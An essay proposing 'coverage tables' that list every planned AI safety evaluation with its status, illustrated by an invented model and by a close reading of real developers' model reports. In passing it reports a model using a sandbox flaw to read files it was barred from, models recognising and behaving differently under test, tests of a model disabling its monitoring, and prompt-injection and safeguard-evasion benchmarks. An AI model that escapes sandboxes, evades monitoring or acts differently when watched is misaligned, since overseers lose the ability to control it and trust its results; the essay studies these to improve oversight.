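# Coverage tables for AI safety evaluations: listing what was planned, run, cut short and dropped

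## What is a coverage table?

A coverage table lists every safety evaluation that an AI developer planned for a model and shows whether the developer carried out each one and, if not, why. Leading AI companies already test their models for dangerous abilities before release and publish results, but they tend to leave out tests that produced no results. A coverage table would also include tests that the developer cut short, skipped, or replaced with an older model's result.

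The full format is still a proposal, so the example here is invented. Suppose a developer is about to release a model called Heron 2, some months after Heron 1.

| Risk domain | Planned evaluation | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 300 exam questions on handling viruses | Run | |
| Cyber | 40 hacking exercises on a practice network, 10 attempts at each | Partly run | 25 exercises finished; the practice network failed in the last week |
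| Biological | Trial in which novices plan laboratory work with and without the model | Run on an earlier model | Done with Heron 1; Heron 2 scores about the same on the exam questions |
| Loss of control | Exercises that give the model a chance to switch off its own monitoring | Dropped | The outside testers' software did not work with Heron 2 |

*Run* means that the developer finished the planned test on the model it is releasing. For example, it put all 300 exam questions to Heron 2 and scored the answers.

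The developer planned 400 attempts at the hacking exercises but completed only 250 before the network failed. A test is *partly run* when the developer starts it on the released model but gives it fewer tasks, attempts, tools or hours than planned. The score from those 250 attempts may still be decent evidence, depending largely on which 15 exercises are missing. If they were the hardest ones, the score mostly reflects how Heron 2 does against easy targets.

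The novice trial did not involve Heron 2. *Run on an earlier model* means that the developer is using a result from a predecessor, or from an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model from some point in its training), as evidence about the model it is releasing. That evidence is only as strong as the argument that the two models are alike. For Heron 2 the argument is weak, because it rests only on similar exam scores.

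*Dropped* means that the developer planned a test but did not run it. Heron 2's developer planned to test whether the model would switch off its own monitoring but didn't, so the developer still doesn't know. There may be a good reason for this, but without the table, outsiders would have no way of learning that the developer had planned the test.

### The tests and the risks behind them

Every row in the example is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as assisting a biological attack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A model that can explain uranium enrichment changes very little for an ordinary person, who still has no centrifuges, but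 it could matter to a state that already has the engineers and the plant. A tester therefore has to decide who the imagined attacker is and what they lack before a score means much.

Tests also differ greatly in how much time and staff they need. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice from an industry body of AI developers, contrasts automated question sets, which a developer can run fairly quickly, with methods that need people. In red teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model. These slower methods give evidence closer to real-world conditions, but they are presumably also the first to be cut short or dropped when a release date moves up.

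Two biology studies show why the mix of tests matters. In one that CSIS describes, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multi-stage work. The first result is alarming and the second reassuring about the same risk, so readers could be misled if a developer planned both kinds of test and published only one.

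A risk domain is a class of harm that developers use to group such tests. The Frontier Model Forum lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and autonomous AI research. It says some developers also assess whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control over it, which is roughly what "loss of control" covers in the Heron 2 table. Companies divide the domains differently. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has headings for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and "AI Self-Improvement".

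### From a test result to a release decision

Developers publish their results in a model report, which they usually call a system card or model card. It covers the model's tests and safeguards and generally comes out with the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), describes in-house teams and outside evaluators doing this testing under intense time pressure.

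Developers first published model reports voluntarily, but laws are starting to require them. California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can meet these obligations. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the New York law requires developers to publish the report before or when they release the model.

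A developer's safety framework connects a score to a decision. In it, the developer names ahead of time the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, and describes what it will do if a model turns out to have them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares twelve such frameworks and lists capability thresholds of this kind among their shared features. The frameworks also tend to cover protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, restrictions on use, and conditions for halting a deployment.

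For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model at CB-1 but below CB-2, and Anthropic released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The CB-2 judgement relied on weaknesses found in Mythos 5.1 that Opus 5.5 had not overcome. To check this judgement, a reader needs to know which tests looked for those weaknesses and whether any test that might have given contrary evidence was dropped.

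### Rows from results and rows from a plan

A results table has one row for each test that produced a score. For Heron 2, it would list the exam questions and the hacking exercises, perhaps with a footnote about the 25, and it might include the Heron 1 trial. The monitoring test produced no score, so it would have no row. Every cell would be full, so the table would look complete, even though the developer carried out only one of its four evaluations as planned.

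A coverage table has a row for each planned test. The developer writes the rows before testing and later fills in what happened to each test, so a test that yields nothing still appears in the table.

The wording of existing model reports shows where a coverage table would add information. Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 meets or exceeds two earlier models "on all cyber evaluations we report in this system card". This limits the claim to the evaluations in the document, though it doesn't suggest that Anthropic held back a bad score. With a coverage table, a reader could compare those evaluations with the ones Anthropic had planned. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 report is closer to a coverage table in layout. Its contents list sorts evaluations by risk domain and then by the threshold they inform, with separate headings for "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities. Someone drawing up a coverage table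 could start from those headings, but would still need the plan to know what else OpenAI had meant to put under each.

Legal wording can also leave out abandoned tests. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises the California requirement as covering assessments "conducted" under the developer's framework, together with their results. On its face, that covers only the tests a developer carried out.

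Outsiders have built their own tables, which have the same limit. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sets seven companies against risk domains. In the July 2025 edition, the biological and chemical entry for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus is "Yes", with more than ten evaluations, and the entry for DeepSeek R1 is "None". The November 2025 edition also notes whether each company tested the version it released. The table is useful, but its compilers worked from what companies had made public, so "None" means that they found nothing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey with a similar grid, presents it as a map of available evidence, warns against reading developers' intentions into the gaps, and discloses that 13 of its 70 underlying values are estimates.

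A developer can have a good reason to drop a test. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that developers can follow, starting with a comparison with earlier models. For a model behind the frontier, this comparison usually shows that risk is low enough. If it doesn't, the developer tests whether the model can supply particular skills that attackers lack. If it can, the developer may simulate large parts of an attack from end to end. A developer could sensibly plan the simulation, find at the comparison stage that the model is weak, and skip the simulation to save money. The coverage table would then list the simulation as dropped, with that reason beside it.

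### Never run, or run and left out

When a test is missing from a model report, outside readers can't tell whether the developer never ran it or ran it and left it out.

When a developer publishes no safety results for a model, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it ran any tests. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post about OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro ("SOTA" is short for state of the art), describes such a case. The writers searched for public safety results on the model and found none. They allowed that OpenAI might have tested it privately, but said they would bet significant money that it had run nothing as comprehensive as the tests it published for a sibling model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. They thought catastrophic misuse highly unlikely, largely because OpenAI's existing filters would apply, and objected mainly to the precedent. An earlier review, *AI companies'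 eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, describes both unpublished results and tests that were apparently never run: Amazon said it had done a little red teaming on its Nova models but shared no results, while some other companies had apparently done no dangerous-capability evaluations at all.

Whether a missing test was never run or was run and left out matters to anyone weighing the risk. If nobody ran it, the developer doesn't know the result either. If the developer ran it, somebody at the company knows the result, and the reader has to wonder why it isn't in the report. Choosing which results to publish based on what they showed is selective reporting, which has a bad history in other fields. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. They find milder habits in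 AI reporting, such as publishing only results from models with safeguards switched on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a way around them.

A coverage table lists a test that never happened as dropped and a test that happened as run. If a test is listed as run but its score is missing from the model report, the reader knows exactly what to ask for. Developers can have good reasons to withhold a score or a method, since some details would help an attacker. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the details to an independent body and print that body's statement, called an attestation, in the report.

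The rows of a coverage table come from a plan, so a danger that nobody thought of does not get even a blank row. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that a safety claim built on evaluations assumes that the evaluators considered every relevant route to harm, including routes that a model might find but they would not.

### Who would fill it in, and who would read it

The developer would have to fill in the table, because nobody else knows what it planned, though outside evaluators could fill in the rows for their own tests. METR, for example, ran tests that Anthropic cites in its assessment of Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up AI research.

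Regulators have more leverage than any other readers. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) promise to release a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, and to give the Commission's AI Office a report, normally without redactions, by the time the model goes on the market. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies sign because regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the EU's AI Act. A coverage table could appear in the full report, the summary or both, and the version for officials could include reasons that the public one leaves out.

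Customers, such as a hospital or a ministry buying access to a model, mostly care about the few rows that touch their own work. Researchers compare reports from different companies, which currently takes a lot of reading. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns model reports into trading cards so that people can compare them and spot gaps, covers 28 models from nine developers and lists the GPT-6 Astra report at 28,000 words.

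Existing proposals include parts of this format. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety card with tick boxes for the kinds of safety a developer tested and a separate section for gaps, where one box reads "Cross-lingual safety behavior not systematically tested". *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes preregistration (recording a dated test plan before anyone knows the results) and has evaluators log and justify each departure from the plan. A transparency proposal from Anthropic would let companies redact sensitive material as long as they briefly identify and justify what they removed. STREAM concerns how clearly a developer reports an evaluation. None of the four requires a row for every planned evaluation, with a status and a reason.

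## What do developers' reports say now about evaluations they skipped, cut short or reused?

Developers admit to skipping, changing and reusing evaluations, and they often explain why. But the admissions are scattered through long documents, sometimes as half a sentence in a paragraph about something else. Anthropic's September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a good example because it is fairly frank and runs to more than 200 pages. Both names refer to the same model. Fable 5.1, the public version, has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser ones.

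The chapters on catastrophic risk, cyberattacks, harmful requests and the misuse of AI agents contain at least nine admissions. The table lists the section where each appears. Anthropic does not use the four statuses, so the last column is a judgement about which one fits best.

| Section | What Anthropic did | Its reason | Nearest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1 | Reserved the right to omit uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier | They are unlikely to change the risk assessment | Dropped, for models it does not name |
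| 2.2.1, 2.2.2 | Took several biology scores, and most of the expert testing, from an earlier snapshot | Refusals lower the scores | Run on an earlier model |
| 2.2.3.1 | Ran a DNA-screening test that it plans to retire | The scores are a poor guide to whether the designs would work | Run |
| 2.3.2 | Did not run its automated tests of AI research skill | Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them | Dropped |
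| 3.2 | Published no cyber results for Fable 5.1 | Safeguards pass cyber requests to an older model, Opus 4.8 | Run on an earlier model |
| 3.3.4 | Retired CyberGym, a hacking benchmark | Saturation | Dropped |
| 3.5.1 | Removed two tasks from a simulated attack and added seven | The two broke in a new test environment | Partly run |
| 4.1, 4.1.3 | Replaced its test conversations on influence operations | The new set covers the old ground and more | Dropped |
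| 5.2.1 | Required outside testers to keep blocking safeguards switched on | Tighter security for more capable models | Run |

Anthropic gives a reason for each of the nine, and none is a shortage of time. Given the time pressure on evaluation teams, it would be a little surprising if Anthropic had finished everything it planned. It comes closest to saying it ran short of time in section 2.4.1, on alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend). There it calls its alignment evidence for Mythos 5.1 somewhat weaker than its evidence for the older Mythos 5, because staff had used the new model for less time.

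### Tests that Anthropic dropped

The clearest example is in section 2.3.2. Anthropic used to score its models on a set of automated AI research tasks and compare their results with those of skilled people. Recent models have passed the highest human scores on many of these tasks, and the results now have little influence on its decisions. "As such, we have not run these automated evaluations for Mythos 5.1," it writes.

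This is a sensible reason. Once a test is saturated, meaning models score too close to the top for it to tell them apart, running it again reveals little. But these tasks helped Anthropic judge whether a model could dangerously speed up AI research, and that judgement now rests mainly on its staff's experience that Mythos 5.1 is not close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic also reports an internal test called CoBench, in which a model has to find the cause of engineering problems its staff once solved. It thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scores below that. METR, the outside evaluator, ran a small number of tests over ten business days. Anthropic keeps many of its other indicators out of the public report because it considers them sensitive. It admits that it is less confident in its assessment of this risk than it used to be,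 partly because its most concrete tests have saturated.

Anthropic's treatment of the DNA-screening test is closer to a coverage table, because it explains in advance why the test may be missing from later reports. The test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that assemble into dangerous viruses but pass the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten viruses, and Anthropic would have wanted all ten before registering even "low concern". But Anthropic doubts that the grading reflects real success, since some designs that would fail in a laboratory can pass and some that might work can fail. It therefore published the result "for completeness" and said it intends to retire the test.

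Anthropic mentions CyberGym's retirement briefly, in a parenthesis within its description of ExploitGym, a newer benchmark. CyberGym asked models to reproduce known software flaws, while ExploitGym asks them to turn such flaws into working attacks, across 869 real cases. The newer test is clearly harder. A reader who had not seen CyberGym in an earlier report could easily miss that Anthropic had retired it.

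Anthropic counts uplift trials among its "high-effort forms of investigation", but says in its September report that it may leave them out for some models, which it doesn't name. Presumably Mythos 5.1 is not one of them, as Anthropic says that model advances the frontier. The matching passage in Anthropic's June report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists the same kinds of evidence without this exception.

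It is hard to tell whether Mythos 5.1 had an uplift trial. Anthropic's list of methods includes "expert red teaming and uplift trials", but the summary table beside it has a row for the red teaming and none for a trial. In the results, experts rate how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, and five biologists work alongside specialists in using language models, but nobody attempts the same task without the model. Anthropic may be calling the expert ratings an uplift trial, or it may have run a controlled trial and left out the figures. A table row giving the trial's status would settle the question.

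### Which version did they test?

In section 2.1.2 of the September report, Anthropic says it ran all the evaluations there on the final snapshot (its word for a checkpoint) of Mythos 5.1. But in section 2.2.1, it says it used several snapshots for chemical and biological testing, including an earlier "helpful-only" one, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Several of the published scores come from that version, and participants in the human testing also "generally used an earlier (but representative) helpful-only snapshot". Perhaps Anthropic meant the first statement to cover only part of the chapter, but a reader who stopped at section 2.1.2 would wrongly conclude that every evaluation used the final snapshot.

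Testing a helpful-only version makes sense because a model that refuses half the questions on a bioweapons test looks less capable than it is, and somebody may later find a way around the refusals. But Anthropic's verdict that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, the novel-weapons threshold, depends on weaknesses that the red teamers reported, such as poor strategic judgement and a shortage of new ideas. Anthropic suspects that these weaknesses were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version than in the one it released. If so, the testing made the released model look safer than it is.

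Anthropic says this modestly lowers its confidence and that it sees similar weaknesses in the released model. It promises to fix the gap in future testing. The doubt also applies to Opus 5.5, because its CB-2 verdict relied on the same weaknesses.

Anthropic reuses results more openly in the cyber chapter. When Fable 5.1's safeguards detect a cyberattack request, most of Anthropic's products pass it to Opus 4.8, an older model. The safeguards fired consistently across every cyber test Anthropic tried, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. It published no cyber scores for Fable 5.1 and pointed readers to the Opus 4.8 report. The scores in the chapter are for Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. This approach seems reasonable as long as Fable 5.1's safeguards hold, which Anthropic tests in the same chapter.

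Developers sometimes disclose in the next model's report that a verdict relied on an earlier model. In June, Anthropic explained that it had tested Mythos 5 directly for the ability to automate research, whereas its verdicts on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had relied on "a bound inherited from a more capable prior model". The reasoning is that a model weaker than one already judged safe enough must be safe enough too. Anthropic began the risk summary in its July report on Opus 5 with a similar comparison, noting that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5. It likewise introduced Sonnet 5 as a model that does not advance its capability frontier. Readers can tell from these comparisons that an older model is part of the argument, but not which individual test results are new.

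### Tests cut short or changed along the way

Readers can sometimes spot a shortened test by comparing the number of runs reported with the number its stated design requires. In ExploitBench, a test of attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Anthropic used 41 flaws, five attempts at each, and two ways of running the model. That makes 410 runs, and the results cover all of them. The Firefox test has 50 types of crash with five attempts at each, and Anthropic reports 245 successes out of 250. The coding-agent test has 122 requests, which Anthropic ran ten times each for a total of 1,220. All three totals match the stated designs. The check fails if a developer planned ten attempts, ran five, and then described the design as five.

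*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes a case in which Anthropic had planned ten attempts per task and then reported on a different basis. The number of attempts can change a result a great deal if a test counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds. The chance of solving the task is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success per attempt and n is the number of attempts. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would have a 41% chance with five attempts and a 65% chance with ten, while its average success rate over all attempts would stay at about 10%. The same model could therefore land above or below a threshold depending on the number of attempts and the scoring method, which the developer might choose after seeing the data. A dated plan would let outsiders see whether that choice had changed.

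Anthropic's account of its "rewind-attacker" test is a good example of how to report changes to an evaluation. In the test, an automated attacker has up to 400 calls to get a safeguarded model to carry out a cyberattack, and it can go back and try another approach whenever the safeguards block it. Anthropic reported that for Fable 5.1 it tightened the test environment, removed the two tasks that no longer worked there, added seven, upgraded the grader and settled on eight runs per model. It then reran the test on three older models so that readers could compare results from the same version.

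Developers describe other changes more vaguely. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran "largely the same" agent-safety tests as for Fable 5 and Opus 5, a phrase that doesn't specify what was different. Under many tables, it notes that older models' scores differ from earlier reports because of "routine evaluation updates". Most of these updates are probably harmless, but some are not trivial. When Anthropic updated a virology exam that uses images, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter for the risk, which is plausible, since both models score more than twice the expert average of 0.221.

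Anthropic combines many benchmarks into a single capability index and prints a value of n beside each model's score. This seems to be the number of benchmarks behind the score, and it is 97 for Mythos 5 and 46 for Mythos 5.1. If that reading is right, the newer model's score is based on fewer than half as many benchmarks. Anthropic prints no explanation beside the figures, so a reader can't tell whether the missing benchmarks were saturated, irrelevant or just unfinished.

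Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the next version to November 9. Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He quotes a passage about an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to produce a scientific plan with the model's help. The teams reported "significant operational issues", which Anthropic attributes to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model. If those issues used up some of the 16 hours, the exercise understates what the model can do. To decide whether a coverage table should list the exercise as run or partly run, the developer would need to work out how much time the teams lost.

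A developer can also run a test in full but report only part of the result. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and that this affected its behaviour, in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the wording and incomplete results make even this figure hard to interpret, and that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Marking the audit "run" in a coverage table would not address these criticisms.

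### Tests changed for security

Some of the changes in 2026 come from worries about the tests themselves. In section 5.2.1, Anthropic says outside evaluators must now work with its blocking safeguards switched on, because it is tightening security as its models become more capable. The rule appears in the description of a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which measures how often a model obeys malicious instructions that an attacker has hidden in, say, an email or a web page. The benchmark uses 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios.

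In some of those scenarios the cyber safeguards trigger and Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1, so the score measures two models and a filter together. That is arguably the right measure for members of the public who want to know how safe the product is, since it is what they will use. It is much less useful to someone who wants to know what Fable 5.1 would do if an attacker got past the filter. Listing this test as "run" is correct but would mislead without a note on these conditions.

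The two tasks missing from the rewind-attacker test were also dropped for a security reason, at least indirectly. They broke when Anthropic strengthened the sandbox, the sealed-off environment where tests run, and added a monitor for escape attempts. That precaution looks justified, since an outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model use a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. As models get better at escaping, developers will probably have to rebuild more of their tests, and each rebuild makes old and new scores harder to compare.

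### When a whole domain goes

A developer can also stop tracking a whole risk domain, which drops all the tests under it. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets which severe risks it tracks, and removed persuasion from the list. It said it would deal with that risk in other ways, including limits on the use of its products for political campaigning.

OpenAI publicly removed persuasion from its framework and gave a reason. But a model report lists tests under the current framework, so someone who starts with a 2026 report can't tell that persuasion was ever included. A coverage table would have the same omission if the developer based its rows only on the current framework. The reader would need a note about the removal or an old copy of the framework.

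Anthropic still tests for something similar, which it calls harmful manipulation. A model reaches the upper threshold, Tier 2, if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also win people's trust and change their beliefs without their noticing. In the test, a helpful-only version of the model runs a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms, either to discourage voting or to inflame social divisions. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels. At the hardest level, Mythos 5.1's median scores in the two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24 and 23.5 for Mythos 5.

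Those scores are in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but it classified the outcome as inconclusive because the scores were near the ceiling and Claude played the people in the simulation, who may be easier or harder to fool than real voters. Anthropic released the model and is still working on a more realistic test. A reader who saw this evaluation listed only as "run" would not know that it left the risk question open.

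### Google, Meta and xAI

Other developers' reports can be late, short or missing altogether. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to be open about its risk assessments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". For at least a week afterwards, outsiders had only that statement as evidence of the testing.

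The same problem limits the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, where "None" means only that the compilers found no published tests. If they had compiled it during the week when Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was missing, that model's entry might well have been "None" too, even though Google said it had run its tests.

When the Gemini card appeared, critics found it thin, and Fortune noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as long and drew similar criticism. In the same period OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", a reason that would apply to every row of a coverage table.

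Google's reporting has since become more structured. In July 2026 Google DeepMind's frontier safety page said that its safety reports would give "the full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans". The page listed only Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had come out in February. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it estimates the harm from different scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own judgement. It calls the estimates highly uncertain but can use them to set priorities. Some scenarios get a test at this stage and others don't, so a coverage table that began with the planned tests would miss those choices.

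Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the company may update its cards from time to time, for example with new evaluations. Without a record of changes, a reader can't tell which results existed on release day. Anthropic puts a dated list of corrections at the front of its reports, and the list in the June report includes even spelling corrections.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) groups risks into two categories, malicious use and loss of control. Other developers break malicious use down further, usually with separate headings for biology and cyberattacks. Broad categories are easier to fill, since a single test is enough to put something under each heading, and a missing biology test is harder to notice when biology has no heading of its own.

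### Which statuses a reader can recover

Of the four statuses, *run* is the easiest to find. If a report gives a score and describes the test, the developer ran it. If the report also gives the number of tasks and attempts, a reader can check that the totals match. It is still harder to find out which safeguards were on and whether the developer considered the result meaningful.

Readers can tell that a test was *run on an earlier model* when the developer says so, as Anthropic does for the helpful-only snapshot. This disclosure may be in a different section from the score, or in the report on the next model. When a report says only that a new model is weaker than an old one, readers know that the developer is relying partly on old evidence, but not which tests that evidence replaces.

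Readers can almost never tell from a report that an evaluation was only *partly run*, because developers describe the test they ended up with and readers would need the plan to see that it was once larger. Readers know that two tasks were removed from the rewind-attacker test only because Anthropic mentioned it. The unexplained drop from 97 to 46 in Anthropic's capability index may or may not be another case.

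Readers can identify a test as *dropped* if it appeared in earlier reports. CyberGym and the AI research tasks did, so a reader comparing reports could have noticed they were gone even if Anthropic hadn't mentioned it. But if a developer planned a new test, hit a problem and gave up before release, as Heron 2's developer did with its monitoring test, no earlier report would mention it. Every dropped test among the nine admissions is either one that Anthropic had used before or a general type of test that it may omit. None is a new test that it planned and then abandoned. A report of this kind would look the same whether there were no such tests or several.

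## What do the reporting standards proposed since 2025 require about missing evaluations?

The standards for reporting AI evaluations that researchers and government bodies have proposed since early 2025 require very little about evaluations that are missing altogether. Nearly all of them concern how to describe a test that a developer has already decided to publish. Some make the developer explain a gap in that test, such as using only half the questions. None requires a full list of planned evaluations, so a developer could follow them closely without naming a test it had abandoned.

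STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, has the most detailed rules on gaps. Many of these rules would work almost unchanged for an evaluation that is missing entirely.

### How STREAM grades a report

STREAM grew out of a checklist that Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, wrote for reading reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. The three lead authors each extended the checklist separately, then merged their drafts. They took comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They also had five people grade two recent model reports with a near-final version of STREAM to see how closely the grades agreed.

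Version 1 covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for chemical and biological capabilities. It excludes red teaming and human uplift studies, although an appendix gives some early advice on uplift studies. Of the four tests planned for the invented model Heron 2, it would cover only the 300 exam questions. The novice trial is an uplift study, and the hacking exercises and the monitoring test belong to other risk domains.

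The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. Three cover the threat: which danger the test is relevant to, which scores would be reassuring or alarming, and what a sample question looks like. Nine cover how the test was built and graded. Three cover elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance, and three cover the scores. Five cover comparisons with human experts, and five cover how the developer interpreted the results. No test has to meet all 28, because some criteria apply only when people grade the answers and others only when a model does.

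Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a longer list of details for full credit. A report gets 1 point if it gives all or most of the details, 0.5 if it gives only the minimum, and 0 if it falls short of the minimum. For example, a developer that reports putting 48 questions to its model earns the full point if the test has only 48 questions. If the test has 100, the developer earns half a point unless it also gives that total and explains how it picked the 48. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report too thin for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion, and they added the half points to give some credit for honest but incomplete efforts.

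### Gaps that a developer has to explain

The rule about subsets of questions is close to the "partly run" row of a coverage table. McCaslin and colleagues include the rule because the choice of questions affects what a score means. If it also applied to hacking tests, Heron 2's developer would have to report that it ran 25 of its 40 exercises and that a network failure determined which ones.

The rule does not cover repeated attempts. Developers have to report how many runs they completed and a measure of uncertainty, but not how many they planned.

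STREAM also covers ablations, which are reruns of a test with one condition changed, such as switching off the safeguards or removing a tool. A developer must report the results or state that it ran no ablations, and it still gets full credit if it explains why it ran none. McCaslin and colleagues hope that regular reporting of ablations will discourage developers from publishing only the conditions that suit them.

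The rules are strictest about human comparisons. A developer that didn't test any people has to explain why, and the standard describes two kinds of good reason. The comparison may be infeasible because of cost, law or danger, or uninformative because models already do far better than experts. For full credit, the developer has to support its reason, perhaps with a rough cost estimate. In the standard's example answer, an imaginary company explains that export-control law would have restricted whom it could recruit and that approvals would have taken 6 to 12 months. The developer must also offer another point of comparison.

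Developers can also earn full credit by explaining why they didn't check an automated grader against human graders, or why they didn't try to get past the model's safeguards. If they tested only an earlier version of the model, they have to estimate how its abilities differ from the released version's, but a brief description in words is enough.

In most of these cases, a good explanation gets the same credit as doing the work. This is a sensible incentive, since a developer loses nothing by admitting to a shortcut. A developer could also get the point every time with a stock excuse, though the need to give supporting details makes that somewhat harder. McCaslin and colleagues argue that when a report omits the human comparison without explanation, readers can't tell whether the developer thought about it carefully or was careless. The same is true when an evaluation is missing, but the standard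 has no criterion for missing evaluations.

### Why leaving out a whole test costs nothing

Graders apply most of the criteria separately to each evaluation in a report, so a developer loses no points for an evaluation it leaves out. Leaving one out can even improve its grades. A developer that ran four biology benchmarks and documented one of them badly would avoid a poor set of grades by reporting only the other three.

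Two other features of the standard have a similar effect. Graders count only what appears in a single document. This saves readers from hunting for a human baseline in another paper, but it also means that graders don't compare a report with the previous one, so they wouldn't notice a retired test such as Anthropic's CyberGym. Some requirements apply only "when applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored one. For example, if a developer shortens a test and describes only the short version, the grader has no reason to think the subset rule applies.

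These limits are mostly deliberate. STREAM's criteria cover only the reporting, so a report can meet them even if the tests are poor. The standard is also meant to let different graders reach similar verdicts, which is possible only if the evidence is in the report. Judging whether a report's list of tests is complete would require a dated plan, and protocols for writing one, such as *PREP-Eval v1.0*, are separate from STREAM.

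One criterion does come close to producing a plan. Developers have to say what evidence would have changed their conclusion about risk and, for full credit, whether they recorded this beforehand in public or with a credible outside body. In the model answer, an imaginary developer has told the British and American government AI institutes in advance that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five things happen:

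- The model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks.
- Novices do at least 30 percentage points better with the model's help.
- Red teamers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal tests find a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel calls for stronger safeguards.

Readers of those conditions would know that the developer had planned an uplift study and a red-team exercise, and could look for the results of both. If every developer met this criterion as fully as the model answer does, readers would have roughly the first two columns of a coverage table, at least for the most important tests.

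### Three reports scored in October 2025

No developer met that criterion when researchers first checked. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports published a few months before the standard existed: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most evaluations, two of the researchers graded the report independently and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, voting in a few cases, and sent their judgments to each company's safety team for comment.

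The three assessors ran short of time on the Gemini report, so only one of them made the first assessment. They disclose this in a footnote, adding that all three discussed the report in detail before agreeing on the grades. A coverage table would contain entries similar to that footnote.

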